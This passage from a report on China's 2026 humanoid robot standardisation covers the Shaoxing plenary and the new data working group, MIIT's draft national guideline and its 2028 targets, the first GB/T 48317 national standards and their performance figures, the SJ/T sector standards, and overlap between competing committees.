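The national template doesn't require a particular test standard, however, and leaves each user to set its own figures. Even if the committee met its six-month goal, a standard proposed in late June would not be ready until late December, after the November deadline. The first sites will therefore have to work without the new standards, but their failure rates and repair records could give the drafters the test data they need.

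## July to September 2026: Standards Week and the draft national guideline

In mid-July the humanoid committee held its 2026 plenary in Shangyu, a district of Shaoxing in Zhejiang province. The committee combined the meeting with a "Standards Week" of talks and working sessions, and set up a seventh working group, WG7, for data. Just over five weeks later MIIT announced a draft national guideline that keeps the six-part structure of the committee's February plan and adds targets for 2028.

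### The plenary in Shaoxing

*Humanoid Robots Still "Lack Data"* (人形机器人仍"缺数据") (Liu, 2026) reports that Vice-Minister Ke Jixin put China's output of humanoids at about 20,000 in 2025 and more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, and expected more than 100,000 for the full year. If the forecast holds, makers will build about five times as many humanoids in 2026 as in 2025, nearly all of them before the committee's main standards exist.

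Ke told the meeting that standards must be put into use and not stay on paper, as Ma (2026) reported in *Nation sets standards to propel humanoid robot industry toward mass production*. Makers were moving from single prototypes and stage shows to batch deliveries, and Ke argued that this required closer coordination between research, production, testing, use and safety work. Ke proposed publicizing the standards more through events such as Standards Week.

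Xie Shaofeng, the committee's chair, called safety governance the first problem the industry has to solve, according to China Science Daily. (The newspaper prints 全治理, probably 安全治理 with a character missing.) Xie wanted a unified technical framework in which open-source projects develop the basic technology and standards build on the results. Xie also chairs the OpenAtom Foundation, which runs such projects. Open-source development doesn't always fit well with standards, since contributors can change the software at any time and a standard is useful largely because it stays the same for a while.

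The Shaoxing plenary is easy to confuse with the HEIS meeting, because Ma calls the plenary the "annual plenary session" and the secretariat calls HEIS the committee's annual meeting. HEIS was a launch event for the standard system, while the plenary dealt more with the committee's own business. Liang Jing, the secretary-general, reported on the first half of the year and set out the plan for the second, and the working groups held their own sessions. The plenary was also a public event with hundreds of guests, and speakers from Galbot, X Square, JD.com and the phone maker Honor talked about their companies' work. Liang also launched another initiative, a "global robot application exploration plan" addressed to organisations that use humanoids.

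In the working group sessions, experts and companies discussed technical trends, progress on the main projects, and what suppliers and customers needed from one another. The groups also invited proposals for new standards. China Science Daily reports that the groups refined their project plans but gives no titles or dates.

A round table discussed safety and ethics ahead of large-scale use. The speakers were the founder of the touch-sensor company PaXini, a co-founder of another robotics company, a Beihang professor, an expert from China Mobile and the chief compliance officer of the car maker NIO. One question was where the ethical limits should lie, but the panel, like the committee, included nobody representing care workers, factory staff or families.

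### A seventh working group, for data

Robots with embodied intelligence learn from recordings of tasks, including camera images, joint positions and the forces on a hand. Cai Chen, a product manager at JD Cloud, told Liu that training a high-quality model takes at least ten million hours of data, while mature datasets contain a few hundred thousand. Gao Jiyang of Galaxea estimated in *China Electronics News* that a person spends about 120,000 waking hours dealing with the physical world by the age of 18. By that estimate, 800,000 hours of recordings would equal the physical experience of fewer than seven 18-year-olds.

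Companies also find it hard to pool their recordings, because robots differ in their build, joints and sensors, and a recording from one may be of little use to another. A standard can let developers see what a recording contains and which robot made it, but it can't remove the differences between robots.

Yin Chengxin of the committee's secretariat told Yang that WG7 would cover the collection, governance and use of data, and that the existing groups did not cover standards for the full data life cycle. But the official description of the February plan, as CCTV reported it, puts that life cycle in the part on brain-like and intelligent computing, which belongs to WG3. The August draft has no separate part for data either. WG7 and WG3 will therefore have to agree on how to divide the data standards.

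China Science Daily and Ma both report that WG7 was founded in July. In an August interview, Yin still spoke of planning to set it up, so the ceremony may have come before the formal decision.

NavInfo (四维图新), a company that makes digital maps for cars, leads the group. The fullest account is Sina Tech's *MIIT's TC8 Data Standards Working Group Is Founded* (工信部TC8数据标准工作组成立, 2026), a trade article that reads much like a company announcement. Liu, writing for National Business Daily, also names NavInfo as the lead organisation, but the article is based largely on an interview with a NavInfo executive. NavInfo's chief executive, Cheng Peng, heads the group himself, according to Internet Info Agency's *NavInfo Leads Development of Humanoid Robot Data Standards* (2026). Neither MIIT nor CIE seems to have announced the choice separately, but Yin spoke at the session that NavInfo convened, so the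 secretariat evidently accepts it.

NavInfo has no seat on the committee, but the choice makes some sense. A humanoid that walks through a building with cameras and laser scanners is in effect making a map. China restricts who may do that, and NavInfo holds the top grade of surveying licence. Meng Qingxin, a senior vice-president at NavInfo, told Liu that the company could also apply methods from connected cars, such as removing personal details from recordings.

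NavInfo would also profit from strict rules, because it sells data compliance services and more companies that handle location data would need them. Meng described the business model to Liu as supervising compliance for as long as a robot is working. PaXini, a co-leader of WG7, is in a similar position because it describes itself as the only company in China cleared to send embodied-intelligence data abroad. The other co-leaders named by Sina Tech are Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research and the software company Kaipuyun (开普云).

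WG7 has a list of 35 standards in 21 subject areas. It plans to finish the structure of its system in 2026 and publish the main standards in 2027. More than 200 people attended its first session, where the likely drafters presented their projects. These are some of them:

| Subject | Lead drafter | What the standard would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The company behind the Shanghai innovation centre | What to record, how to record it and how to check the quality |
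| Data from robots at work | Zhejiang innovation centre | The minimum data needed in five settings, from factories to rehabilitation |
| Touch data | PaXini | A common way to collect and process data from different kinds of sensor |
| Metadata | UBTech | How to describe a recording |
| Data formats | Wuhan University | How to store several kinds of data and align them in time |
| Location data | A map review centre under the Ministry of Natural Resources | How to disguise coordinates and keep robots out of sensitive places |
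| Workplace privacy | NavInfo | What a robot may see and send in a factory, laboratory or meeting room |
| Emotional data | The national robot test centre in Chongqing | How to protect what a companion robot learns about its user |

The data-collection standard is the only one Sina Tech reports as an approved MIIT project. Its plan number ends in SJ, the code for electronics, so it should become a sector standard. The others range from drafts to ideas, and the Chongqing centre had not yet applied for its project.

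A hypothetical recording of a robot picking up a cup illustrates the purpose of the metadata and format standards. UBTech proposes five levels of description. The dataset might be kitchen tasks, the task set picking up cups, the record set a single attempt, the modality set the camera images or the touch readings, and the field the time of one reading. Wuhan University's standard would synchronize the camera images with the touch readings. If the touch readings lag by a tenth of a second, a model trained on them may learn to squeeze too late.

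PaXini's project on touch data would partly meet Peng Zhihui's February call for a standard approach to touch sensors, since it would standardise the data but not the sensor.

The privacy projects address a gap in May's lifecycle specification, which had little on what a robot records while in use. NavInfo's draft has four principles: a lawful purpose, minimal data, protection by default, and processing on the robot where possible. Zhu Dawei, who presented it, was mainly concerned with companies' secrets and even state secrets. The Chongqing project is closer to a family's concerns, such as how long a companion robot may keep a record of its user's moods and what happens to the data when the person stops using the robot.

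Other bodies are also working in WG7's field. CESI already had a sector standard on collecting embodied-intelligence data awaiting approval, and it covered nearly the same subject as the Shanghai project. By late September SAMR and SAC had published two national guidance documents, GB/Z 220-2026 on platforms that generate data and GB/Z 218.1-2026 on the quality of real-world data, according to CNFOL's *Embodied Intelligence Has National Standards* (具身智能有了国家标准, 2026). Guidance documents rank below recommended national standards, so they may not trigger SAMR's rule against duplicate sector standards. WG7's drafters would still have to explain any departure from the guidance to companies that already follow it.

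### Safety: what has begun and what is planned

During Standards Week the committee presented its progress on a framework for safety standards, a more detailed plan for one part of the February system. Yin said its main idea is to combine active and passive safety at every stage, from research and training through deployment, operation and maintenance to retirement.

Active safety features prevent accidents, while passive ones limit the harm when an accident happens. In a car, automatic braking is active and an airbag is passive. In a humanoid, slowing down when a child comes near would be active, and padding over the elbows would be passive.

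Emergency stops are more complicated for two-legged robots. Cutting the power makes a factory arm safe, but a humanoid may collapse on the person who pressed the button. A good standard would have to specify how the robot should stop as well as how fast, and the requirements may differ when the robot is carrying something or standing on stairs.

Yin spoke about work in progress and future plans in much the same tone, and they are easy to mix up:

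| Measure | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Framework for safety standards | Research under way; progress presented in July |
| Several mandatory national standards | Research and preliminary study begun |
| A mandatory safety guide and "red-line" standards | Next step |
| Accident database | Next step |
| Market access rules based on built-in safety | Next step |

Preliminary study comes before a formal proposal, so even the mandatory standards were at a very early stage. In December MIIT was still asking for objections to a project on electrical safety. Drafting a mandatory national standard can take 24 months, and makers usually need time to adapt after that. A project approved at the end of 2026 might therefore not bind anyone before 2029.

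The committee can't approve mandatory standards itself, but it can do the technical work and persuade MIIT to propose a project.

An accident database would be valuable even without binding limits. If humanoids from three makers fell over in similar ways within a year, each maker would see a few isolated faults, but someone with all the reports might notice that the robots used the same supplier's knee motor. However, makers have a reason to keep quiet about accidents, and a voluntary standard can't make them report. Yin did not explain who would have to file reports or who could read them.

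The market access rules the secretariat wants are the most ambitious item. They would presumably stop a maker from selling a humanoid until it had met some safety requirement. SAMR bars ministries from writing licensing conditions into sector standards, so the rules would have no force without a mandatory national standard or a regulation.

### Writing standards for products that keep changing

Yin told Yang that humanoid technology changes every month and often every week, while other industries upgrade theirs by the year. MIIT had counted more than 330 Chinese models in January, and by 20 July there were more than 400, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

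The secretariat wants to start work on standards while products are still in development. Its slogan is 研发即预研、量产即贯标, roughly "development is preliminary study, mass production is compliance". Companies would work out possible requirements as they build prototypes and train models, and a standard would be ready by the time production starts.

An engineer developing a new wrist joint, for example, already measures how hot it gets and how many movements it survives. If the company shares its test method, the drafters have a starting point when the joint goes on sale. They also get test data, which they would otherwise struggle to collect within the committee's six-month target.

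The drawback is that the data come from the companies furthest ahead. A requirement based on one company's prototype may reflect that company's design more than what makes a joint good in general. A rival with a lighter or cheaper design would then have to change it or sell outside the standard. Nobody has yet compared the two designs after years of use.

Yin's other measures should reduce this risk somewhat. The secretariat intends to collect feedback on how standards work in practice, review obstacles regularly and shorten the time between revisions. But a supplier that has bought tooling for one connector can't replace it every year, and a factory gains little from a standardized part if the standard changes before the factory needs a spare.

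Vocabulary, file formats and test methods are much safer to standardize early than connectors, because they don't force a maker to build its robot in a particular way. A connector standard requires every maker to adopt the same shape. Yin listed mechanical and electrical interfaces among parts makers' most urgent needs, so the committee will have to set some standards of this kind while the technology is still changing.

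Waiting also has drawbacks. If makers build 100,000 robots this year with incompatible joints and batteries, their owners will need separate spare parts for years. It might be sensible to fix interfaces now for parts that have changed little from one model to the next and wait on the others, but Yin didn't say how the secretariat chooses.

Yin thinks companies willingly follow a standard if it solves a problem, is practical and makes them more efficient. The secretariat plans separate training for leading and small companies, along with toolkits that include test templates and management software. These would help small makers that can't afford a standards department.

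### The draft guideline

On 24 August MIIT announced the draft *National Guide to Building the Humanoid Robot Industry Standard System (2026 Edition)* (国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南（2026版）). The ministry accepted comments from 25 August to 23 September.

The ministry's science and technology department organised the drafting, according to Securities Times' *National Guide Opens for Public Comment* (国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南公开征求意见, 2026). The press reports name no individual drafters or companies. The humanoid committee's secretariat very likely contributed. In an interview published 11 days before the consultation opened, Yin listed a "construction guide" (建设指南), the same term used in the draft's title, among the secretariat's results. The draft's six areas also have the same names as the six parts of the February system.

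MIIT defines a humanoid robot as a new generation of AI-driven intelligent terminal that has human-like form and abilities and can carry out complex tasks autonomously. Chinese officials also use "terminal" (终端) for phones and similar devices, so the definition places humanoids close to the electronics industry, which MIIT already oversees.

Yicai praised the definition in an editorial, arguing that the world had lacked an accurate one and that companies should not be able to use the name as they please. But the definition doesn't settle whether a robot with a human-like upper body on wheels qualifies, or how much of a task a robot must do without an operator. Read strictly, it would exclude a two-legged machine that a person steers by remote control, even though the machine could injure someone just as badly by falling over. This imprecision matters little in a plan, but a safety standard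 would need a more exact definition.

MIIT wants work in all six areas, from common foundations to safety and ethics. Xinhua and Yicai report several specific subjects:

- **Capability grading.** MIIT wants a system of methods for grading what a humanoid can do. A national scale could replace local ones such as the four levels in Pudong, and buyers could compare robots without relying on each maker's own terms.
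- **Identifiers.** The subjects here are the definition of a robot's unique identifier, the coding rules and the way to read the code. The committee's 29-character code is an obvious candidate, though MIIT proposed a different one for all robots in November.
- **Factory work.** Requirements would cover how well a humanoid handles its tasks and adapts to its surroundings in structured and semi-structured workplaces. An assembly line where every part arrives in the same tray is structured. A storeroom where people keep moving the boxes is semi-structured at best.
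- **Open source.** MIIT wants rules for open hardware and software, open interfaces, data sharing, the running of open-source communities and the certification of compatible products. This is close to what Xie had argued for in Shaoxing.
- **Ethics.** Standards would set ethical limits on research and use, and provide for assessments of social impact.

Social-impact assessment is the item least familiar to engineers. Under such a standard, a care home might ask, before buying humanoids, what contact with staff residents would lose and whether they could refuse to have a robot in the room. The standard could make these assessments more thorough and easier to compare, but if it were voluntary, a care home could skip the assessment altogether.

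### The targets for 2028

MIIT proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, covering testing and evaluation methods, key technologies, platforms and systems, uses, and safety governance. That would mean completing three or four a month until the end of 2028. The February system has no separate part for testing, so including it in this target is useful.

The number may be easier to reach than it looks. According to the draft, more than 100 humanoid standards are already in development or preliminary study in China and abroad. Xinhua doesn't report whether group standards would count. If they do, associations could supply many of the 100 quickly, as those in Shanghai have shown. The number would be much harder to reach with only national and sector standards.

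The other target is for more than 200 companies to promote and apply the standards. The Chinese phrase, 开展标准宣贯和实施推广, covers training and publicity as well as use, so a company might qualify by teaching its staff about a standard without having any products tested. China had about 140 humanoid makers at the start of the year, so to reach 200, MIIT would probably have to include suppliers and customers or count newer makers.

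A similar guide for the AI industry gives some idea of what these targets mean. MIIT issued it in June 2024 with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and SAC. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025).

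| | February 2026 system | August 2026 draft | 2024 AI guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The humanoid committee | MIIT, for consultation | MIIT and three other national bodies |
| Field | Humanoids and embodied intelligence | Humanoids | AI, including embodied intelligence |
| Structure | Six parts | The same six | Seven parts |
| Standards | Initial list of 52 projects | At least 100 by 2028 | More than 50 new national and sector standards by 2026 |
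| Companies | No reported target | More than 200 by 2028 | More than 1,000 by 2026 |
| International standards | No reported target | No reported number | Part in at least 20 |

MIIT wants twice as many standards for humanoids as for the whole AI industry, but its target for the number of companies is only a fifth as large. Humanoids need separate requirements for hands, joints, batteries and sensors as well as software, and the field had almost no standards of its own when the committee started. AI already had some, and far more companies use it. The two totals for standards may also include different kinds.

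The AI guide pairs its target for companies with measures such as training courses and advice. In the Chinese text, MIIT and its partners ask industry associations and standards bodies to explain the standards to companies and guide companies towards meeting them. The guide has no penalties for companies that ignore it.

The August draft would also be a second national plan covering some of the same software as the AI guide. The guide lists embodied intelligence as a key technology, with standards on simulation, navigation and learning, and lists intelligent robots separately as products. Unlike the February system's title, the draft's title does not mention embodied intelligence. The software of a company that makes warehouse arms might therefore be covered by the AI guide and the committee's February system, but not clearly by the new draft.

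### What the ministry's name would add

If MIIT issues the guide, it will still be a plan, but more organisations will have reason to follow it. The humanoid committee can use its February system to direct its own working groups. With a ministry guide, MIIT can also assign work to other committees under it and to provincial industry departments.

SAC, which controls national standards projects, signed the AI guide and may also sign the humanoid one. If it does, the guide could help divide the work between MIIT's committee and the national committees that already write robot and AI standards. If MIIT issues the guide alone, it will still cover the whole country but will have less authority over those national committees.

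Anyone had 30 days to object to the August draft, whereas press reports of the February system mention no public comment period. The consultation let suppliers, hospitals and care homes without a seat on the committee ask for changes to the plan before drafters begin on the individual standards.

As of early December 2026, ten weeks after comments closed, MIIT does not seem to have issued a final version or published the comments or its replies. It is still unknown which bodies will sign, and the targets could change. CSET's translation of the draft AI guide includes a target for key-technology and application projects that the final AI guide lacks.

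MIIT may still publish the guide despite the delay. The AI guide is dated 5 June 2024, but the government didn't post it online until 2 July, so a signed text can go unpublished for weeks. The "2026 Edition" could also appear after 2026, since MIIT and SAC issued the 2024 edition of the intelligent manufacturing guide in March 2025. For now, the committee's own February plan is the one in use.

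## Autumn 2026: the first national standards come from another committee

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots come from the robot committee (SAC/TC 591), which is older than MIIT's humanoid committee. According to CCTV, SAMR confirmed on 15 October 2026 that it had approved them. They take effect on 1 April 2027 and are recommended standards, so compliance is voluntary.

In November MIIT approved five sector standards from the humanoid committee. They took effect immediately, before the national standards that another committee had finished earlier.

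### From project to publication

SAMR approved the six standards in its Announcement No. 43 of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). SAMR numbers these announcements in order, and No. 33, its *Announcement on 323 Recommended National Standards* (关于批准发布《船用外螺纹青铜截止阀》等323项推荐性国家标准和7项推荐性国家标准修改单的公告, 2026), is dated 30 July, so No. 43 must fall between 30 July and 15 October.

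Five of the six form one series, GB/T 48317, *Technical Requirements for Humanoid Robots*. Its parts cover general requirements, environmental perception, decision and planning, motion control, and manipulation. The sixth is a specification for simulation test platforms, with its own title and presumably its own number. Economic Information Daily, which took the titles from the national standards platform, gives the numbers for motion control (GB/T 48317.4-2026) and manipulation (GB/T 48317.5-2026). Gasgoo gives the number for perception (GB/T 48317.2-2026).

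The series became an official project in April 2025, eight months before MIIT founded the humanoid committee. UBTech, the Beijing innovation centre, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others initiated it, according to Science and Technology Daily's *First National Technical Standards for Humanoid Robots Become Projects* (首批人形机器人技术国标立项, 2025). Pang Jianxin, a vice-president of UBTech, told the newspaper that robots on the market could already carry loads, pick up small objects and do housework. But nobody had agreed on what such work required, so buyers had no technical standard for accepting robots and regulators had none for supervising them.

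Publication followed about 18 months later, the normal legal limit for drafting a recommended national standard, so the robot committee kept roughly to schedule. The April 2025 reports list the four technical parts but not the simulation specification, which may have started later.

The robot committee's six standards include separate texts on three of the four urgent subjects in MIIT's 2024 proposal for the humanoid committee. The exception is the interfaces of core components. Because SAMR's rules bar sector standards that duplicate national ones, ten months before the HEIS meeting the 2025 projects took over much of the work that MIIT had planned for its own committee.

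### The robot committee and its drafters

The Beijing Research Institute of Automation for Machinery Industry runs the robot committee's secretariat and coordinated the work on the series. Yang Qiuying, an engineer at the institute, is secretary-general of the committee's working group for humanoid robots. Yang told Science and Technology Daily that clear standards would help companies make robots that work reliably in real use, which mass production depends on.

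Press reports name eight main organisations behind the six standards. Five of these organisations also have a member on the humanoid committee, according to SESEC's list.

| Organisation | Reported role | Seat on the humanoid committee |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing innovation centre | Led motion control; co-led perception, decision and planning, and manipulation | Yes, a deputy chair |
| UBTech | Led manipulation; helped draft perception | Yes |
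| Jianghuai Advanced Technology Center | Took part in all six | Yes |
| Unitree | Helped draft perception | Yes, a deputy chair |
| Xiaomi Robotics | Helped draft perception | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Co-initiated the series | No |
| Daimon Robotics | Helped draft perception | No |
| Dobot | Helped draft motion control and manipulation | No |

The Beijing centre's roles come from the Beijing Municipal Government. Gasgoo also names Pujiang National Laboratory as a drafter, but this is probably another name for the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

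The Jianghuai centre, a research organisation in Anhui province, worked with two local universities and the companies Zerith, JEE Technology and Openmind Intelligence, according to Anhuinews' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026). None of these partners has a seat on the humanoid committee, so counting them would lower the overlap to five organisations out of 13.

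Neither figure is a reliable estimate for all the drafters, because many of the names come from articles about one company's or province's contribution, and drafters that sought no publicity are missing. The overlap is also between employers, not individuals. For example, E Lei, who heads standards work at the Beijing centre, spoke for the team that led the motion-control part, but Xiong Youjun represents the centre on the humanoid committee.

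Gasgoo's headline credits Daimon with all six standards, but the article describes its work on only one, the part on perception. Daimon makes touch sensors that use a camera to detect how a soft surface deforms. Gasgoo calls it the only maker of such sensors among the drafters and reports that the group worked its members' experience with them into the standard. Gasgoo does not report whether makers of other kinds of touch sensor had an equal say.

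### What the standards require

Beijing Daily published the most detailed account of the contents, based on an interview with E Lei. It illustrates the series with a robot that takes a cup of water from a table and hands it to someone sitting two metres away. The robot has to locate the cup and the person (perception), work out a route and sequence of actions (decision and planning), walk without falling (motion control), and grasp and hand over the cup (manipulation). The general part supplies the common terms and framework.

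These are the figures the newspaper gives. It does not state which part contains the two walking speeds.

| Subject | Figure | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in extracting and combining information | At least 95% | Requirement |
| Updates on the state of the robot's own body | At least 200 a second | Requirement |
| Time to calculate whole-body movement | At most 20 milliseconds | Requirement |
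| Control cycle of each joint | At most 1 millisecond | Recommendation |
| Top stable walking speed, unloaded on flat ground | At least 1 m/s | Requirement |
| Walking speed near people | At most 0.5 m/s | Recommendation |
| Grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% success | Requirement |
| Grasping soft or fragile objects | At least 85% success | Requirement |
| Moving a heavy object to a set place | 15 kg or more | Recommendation |

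Chinese drafters use 应 ("shall") for a requirement and 宜 ("should") for a recommendation. The standard's limit on joint cycle time is a recommendation, while its limit on the time taken to calculate movements is a requirement. A robot whose joints take 1.5 milliseconds per cycle can therefore still conform, but one that needs 30 milliseconds to calculate its movements cannot.

The three timing figures describe nested loops. The robot measures its joints and posture 200 times a second, or once every 5 milliseconds. In the 20 milliseconds allowed for one whole-body calculation, it can take four readings and adjust each joint's motor 20 times. A robot walking at 1 m/s moves two centimetres in that time. E Lei said that below 200 updates a second, a humanoid can barely move or moves too awkwardly to work.

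E Lei described the figures as minimums that the drafters settled through repeated discussions with leading companies, start-ups and users. For some abilities, the minimum is very low. The Beijing centre's robot, Tiangong Ultra, won a 100-metre race in August in 8.64 seconds, an average of 11.6 m/s.

The grasping figures are stricter, but still too low for factory work. A robot that only just met the 95 percent and 90 percent figures would pick up the cup about 86 percent of the time, if the errors were independent and every misreading spoiled the attempt. The official template for MIIT's workplace training programme uses a 99 percent target for plugging in battery connectors. A factory manager could use the national standard to rule out weak robots, but would still have to set a stricter target for the job.

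Low thresholds go out of date slowly, which matters for a text that took 18 months to write. The common definitions may be more useful than the thresholds. Companies currently calculate "items sorted per hour" in different ways, according to Beijing Daily, so buyers cannot compare the results.

The newspaper calls the 0.5 m/s limit a "safety red line" but also describes it as a suggested maximum, and it is a recommendation in a voluntary standard. Following it would still reduce the harm from a collision, since halving a robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. But the limit does little about falls. A 60 kg robot walking at 0.5 m/s has 7.5 joules of kinetic energy. If it falls and its centre of mass drops 80 centimetres, it releases about 470 joules, some 60 times as much. The series has no separate part on safety.

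E Lei also said that the standards cover interfaces and protocols, and compared them to a standard screw hole in a car, which lets a parts maker supply many manufacturers without studying each vehicle. None of the reported figures concerns interfaces, though the general part may cover them.

The simulation specification sets a common platform structure and test methods. Beijing Daily compares it to a virtual examination hall, where different companies can be tested in the same scenes under the same rules at different times.

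### The test methods begun in August

Laboratories still need agreed ways to check these figures. Work on a separate national series, *Test Methods for Humanoid Robots*, began on 13 August 2026 in Wuhan's Optics Valley, a technology district. The series has seven standards, including ones on general rules, perception, decision and planning, and motion control, according to Securities Times.

The newspaper does not name the committee in charge. It is most likely the robot committee, because the titles the newspaper lists match the parts of GB/T 48317.

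More than 200 people attended the launch. The companies included Unitree, Xiaomi Robotics, ZTE, DEEP Robotics and Galbot, which all have seats on the humanoid committee, and MagicLab, Horizon Robotics and LinkerBot, which do not. Attendance does not prove that a company is drafting a standard. Six universities also took part, including Wuhan University and Germany's University of Bamberg.

If drafting takes the usual 16 to 18 months, the texts will be ready around the start of 2028, about nine months after GB/T 48317 takes effect. The technical requirements may include some test instructions, but until the new series appears, two laboratories could get different results for the same robot and both claim to have followed the standard.

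### The humanoid committee's five sector standards

MIIT approved the humanoid committee's five standards in Announcement No. 30 of 16 November 2026, according to CNFOL's *MIIT Publishes Five Humanoid Robot Standards* (工信部发布5项人形机器人标准, 2026). They appear to be the committee's first sector standards.

| Number | Subject | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SJ/T 12353—2026 | Training grounds | Layout, equipment, data collection, networks and safety at sites where robots practise tasks |
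| SJ/T 12354—2026 | Training data | Management from collection and labelling to storage, use and destruction |
| SJ/T 12355—2026 | Grading of intelligence | Six levels, L0 to L5 |
| SJ/T 12356—2026 | Electric joints | Interfaces, performance and tests for joints in the torso, legs and elsewhere |
| SJ/T 12357—2026 | Dexterous hands | Design, testing, evaluation and delivery |

The standards on joints and hands cover component interfaces, the only subject called urgent in 2024 that has no separate part in the national series. A joint with a common interface is also closer to E Lei's example of the screw hole than any specific requirement reported from that series.

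The grading standard assesses a robot in four areas: perception and cognition, decision-making and learning, execution, and cooperation and interaction. It gives buyers a common scale but adds to existing confusion, because Pudong's 2024 guideline for humanoids already uses levels L1 to L4. Unless a seller names the standard, "L3" could mean the second-highest level on Pudong's scale or the third-highest on MIIT's.

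The committee had aimed to finish each standard within six months. All five came out less than 11 months after the committee was founded, which was faster than the national series. CNFOL does not report when work on each one began, so it is unclear whether they met the six-month target.

### The AI subcommittee's projects

The AI subcommittee (SAC/TC 28/SC 42) works on the software side of the field. Its projects deal with embodied intelligence in any kind of robot, and all are due to become non-binding guidance documents.

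The statuses below come from SESEC's table of early 2026, except where a later report updates them.

| Subject | Project | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Large models for robots | 20252044-Z | Public comment |
| Embodied intelligence systems | 20252046-Z | Public comment |
| Platforms that generate data | 20252045-Z | Apparently published as GB/Z 220-2026 |
| Data quality | 20252047-Z | Apparently published, at least in part, as GB/Z 218.1-2026 |
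| Grading | 20252043-Z | Conflicting reports |
| Application framework and interfaces | 20255554-Z | Drafting |
| Trustworthiness | 20255545-Z | Drafting |
| Training grounds | 20255546-Z | Drafting |
| Evaluation | 20255547-Z | Drafting |

SESEC lists the grading project as cancelled and gives no reason. But in October, Gasgoo reported that a national guidance document with almost the same title, which Daimon had helped draft, had reached the approval stage. SESEC's table may contain a mistake, or the subcommittee may have revived the project under a new number. Gasgoo's article relies heavily on Daimon's account of its own work, so it does not settle the matter.

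If the project really ended, the subcommittee may have coordinated with MIIT and left the subject to it. If SAMR and SAC publish the document after all, China will have one official scale for humanoids and another for embodied intelligence. Two scales could make sense, since intelligent robots that aren't humanoid, such as warehouse arms, also need grades, but a humanoid with good software would then have a grade on each.

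A new working group, WG 41, discussed four newer projects at a meeting in mid-2026, according to SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026*. The projects cover simulation platforms, operating systems, systems that link data collection to training and use, and general performance requirements with test methods. More than 90 people attended the group's session. SESEC places WG 41 directly under the parent committee, SAC/TC 28, but does not explain how it relates to the subcommittee's own working group on embodied intelligence.

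### Competition and coordination

SESEC suspects that MIIT's own committees compete with the AI subcommittee, while CESI has promised to align its standards and evaluation benchmarks with the humanoid committee's.

The autumn's standards lend some support to SESEC's view. The humanoid committee now has a standard on training grounds, while the AI subcommittee is drafting guidance on them. Both have also dealt with training data. A company building a training ground could have two official descriptions of how to lay it out. Even more bodies are involved in testing. The robot committee has its simulation specification, WG 41 has projects on simulation and performance tests, and MIIT already has YD/T 6770-2026, the benchmark standard that Economic Information Daily reported in June.

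According to SESEC, MIIT administers SAC/TC 28 and guides it jointly with SAC, so the ministry has influence over both sides of the competition. Any rivalry is therefore partly about which of the ministry's institutes does the work.

Some people are involved in both groups. Sun Chuanxing of CESI has a post in each. Dong Jian, also of CESI, is a member of the humanoid committee and chaired a session on computer hardware at the SAC/TC 28 meeting. Even if they notice a duplicate project, they may be unable to stop it, because MIIT approves one group's projects and SAC approves the other's.

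SESEC's two articles on the humanoid committee do not mention the robot committee, which produced the first national standards. Official links to the robot committee look weaker. The institute that runs its secretariat has no seat on the humanoid committee, and CIE is not among the reported drafters of the national series. Most of the connection comes through companies. UBTech and Unitree have people working on both sets of standards and would have to build robots that satisfy both, so they have a strong reason to object to contradictions.

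SAMR's rules also favour the national committees in the long run, because a new national standard replaces the corresponding sector standard. SESEC says that guidance documents are increasingly a step towards full national standards and may one day support rules on market access. If the AI subcommittee's guidance on training grounds became a national standard, it could eventually replace the humanoid committee's standard.

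### Who can approve what

The launch in Wuhan also introduced a local body, the Hubei working group on humanoids and embodied intelligence. It has 29 founding organisations and is part of the province's committee for electronics standards.

On 25 August, Hangzhou's market regulator led the creation of a consortium to develop standards, testing and certification for embodied intelligence. During a trial period, the consortium compiled and checked 76 test methods that no existing standard covered, according to Hangzhou Daily's *What Humanoid Robots Lack Most Is a Ruler* (人形机器人最缺一把"尺子", 2026). The consortium also works with the German testing company TÜV Rheinland to help exporters meet foreign rules.

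According to the newspaper's text, Hangzhou's group standard is the first for rating the maturity of humanoid makers' quality management. The headline more broadly calls it the country's "first group standard", but Shanghai organisations had published group standards for the field in 2024.

None of the technical committees can approve a standard on its own authority:

| Body | What it mainly prepares | Who approves the result | Example |
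|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid committee (MIIT/TC8) | Sector standards | MIIT | SJ/T 12355—2026, grading |
| MIIT's AI committee | Sector standards | MIIT | Probably YD/T 6770-2026, benchmark tests |
| Robot committee (SAC/TC 591) | National standards | SAMR and SAC | GB/T 48317.2-2026, perception |
| AI subcommittee (SAC/TC 28/SC 42) | National standards and guidance documents | SAMR and SAC | GB/Z 220-2026, data platforms |
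| Hubei's working group | Local standards, presumably | The provincial standards department | None reported |
| Hangzhou's consortium | Test methods and group standards | For a group standard, the association that issues it | Rating of quality management |
| Associations and learned societies, such as CIE | Group standards | The association or society itself | Probably the lifecycle specification of May 2026 |

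## 2026: the work at ISO and the place of foreign companies

Chinese companies sell humanoids abroad, where Chinese standards have no official status. According to China Electronics News, Xu Xiaolan of CIE said that China accounted for 90 percent of the world's humanoid shipments in 2025, and that exports in the first quarter of 2026 were up 210 percent on a year earlier. Chinese experts who want other countries to use their methods normally go to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where each member country is represented by one national standards body. SAC represents China.

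Yin Chengxin of the humanoid committee's secretariat told Yang that the committee planned to join and lead international projects and turn good "Chinese solutions" into international consensus, but Yin named no project. The main ISO project on humanoids is instead led by people from the Beijing Research Institute of Automation for Machinery Industry (RIAMB), which hosts the robot committee's secretariat.

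### How ISO members agree on a text

ISO's robotics committee, ISO/TC 299, has 33 participating members and 10 observers, according to ISO. Sweden's standards institute runs the secretariat. The committee's scope excludes toys and military applications.

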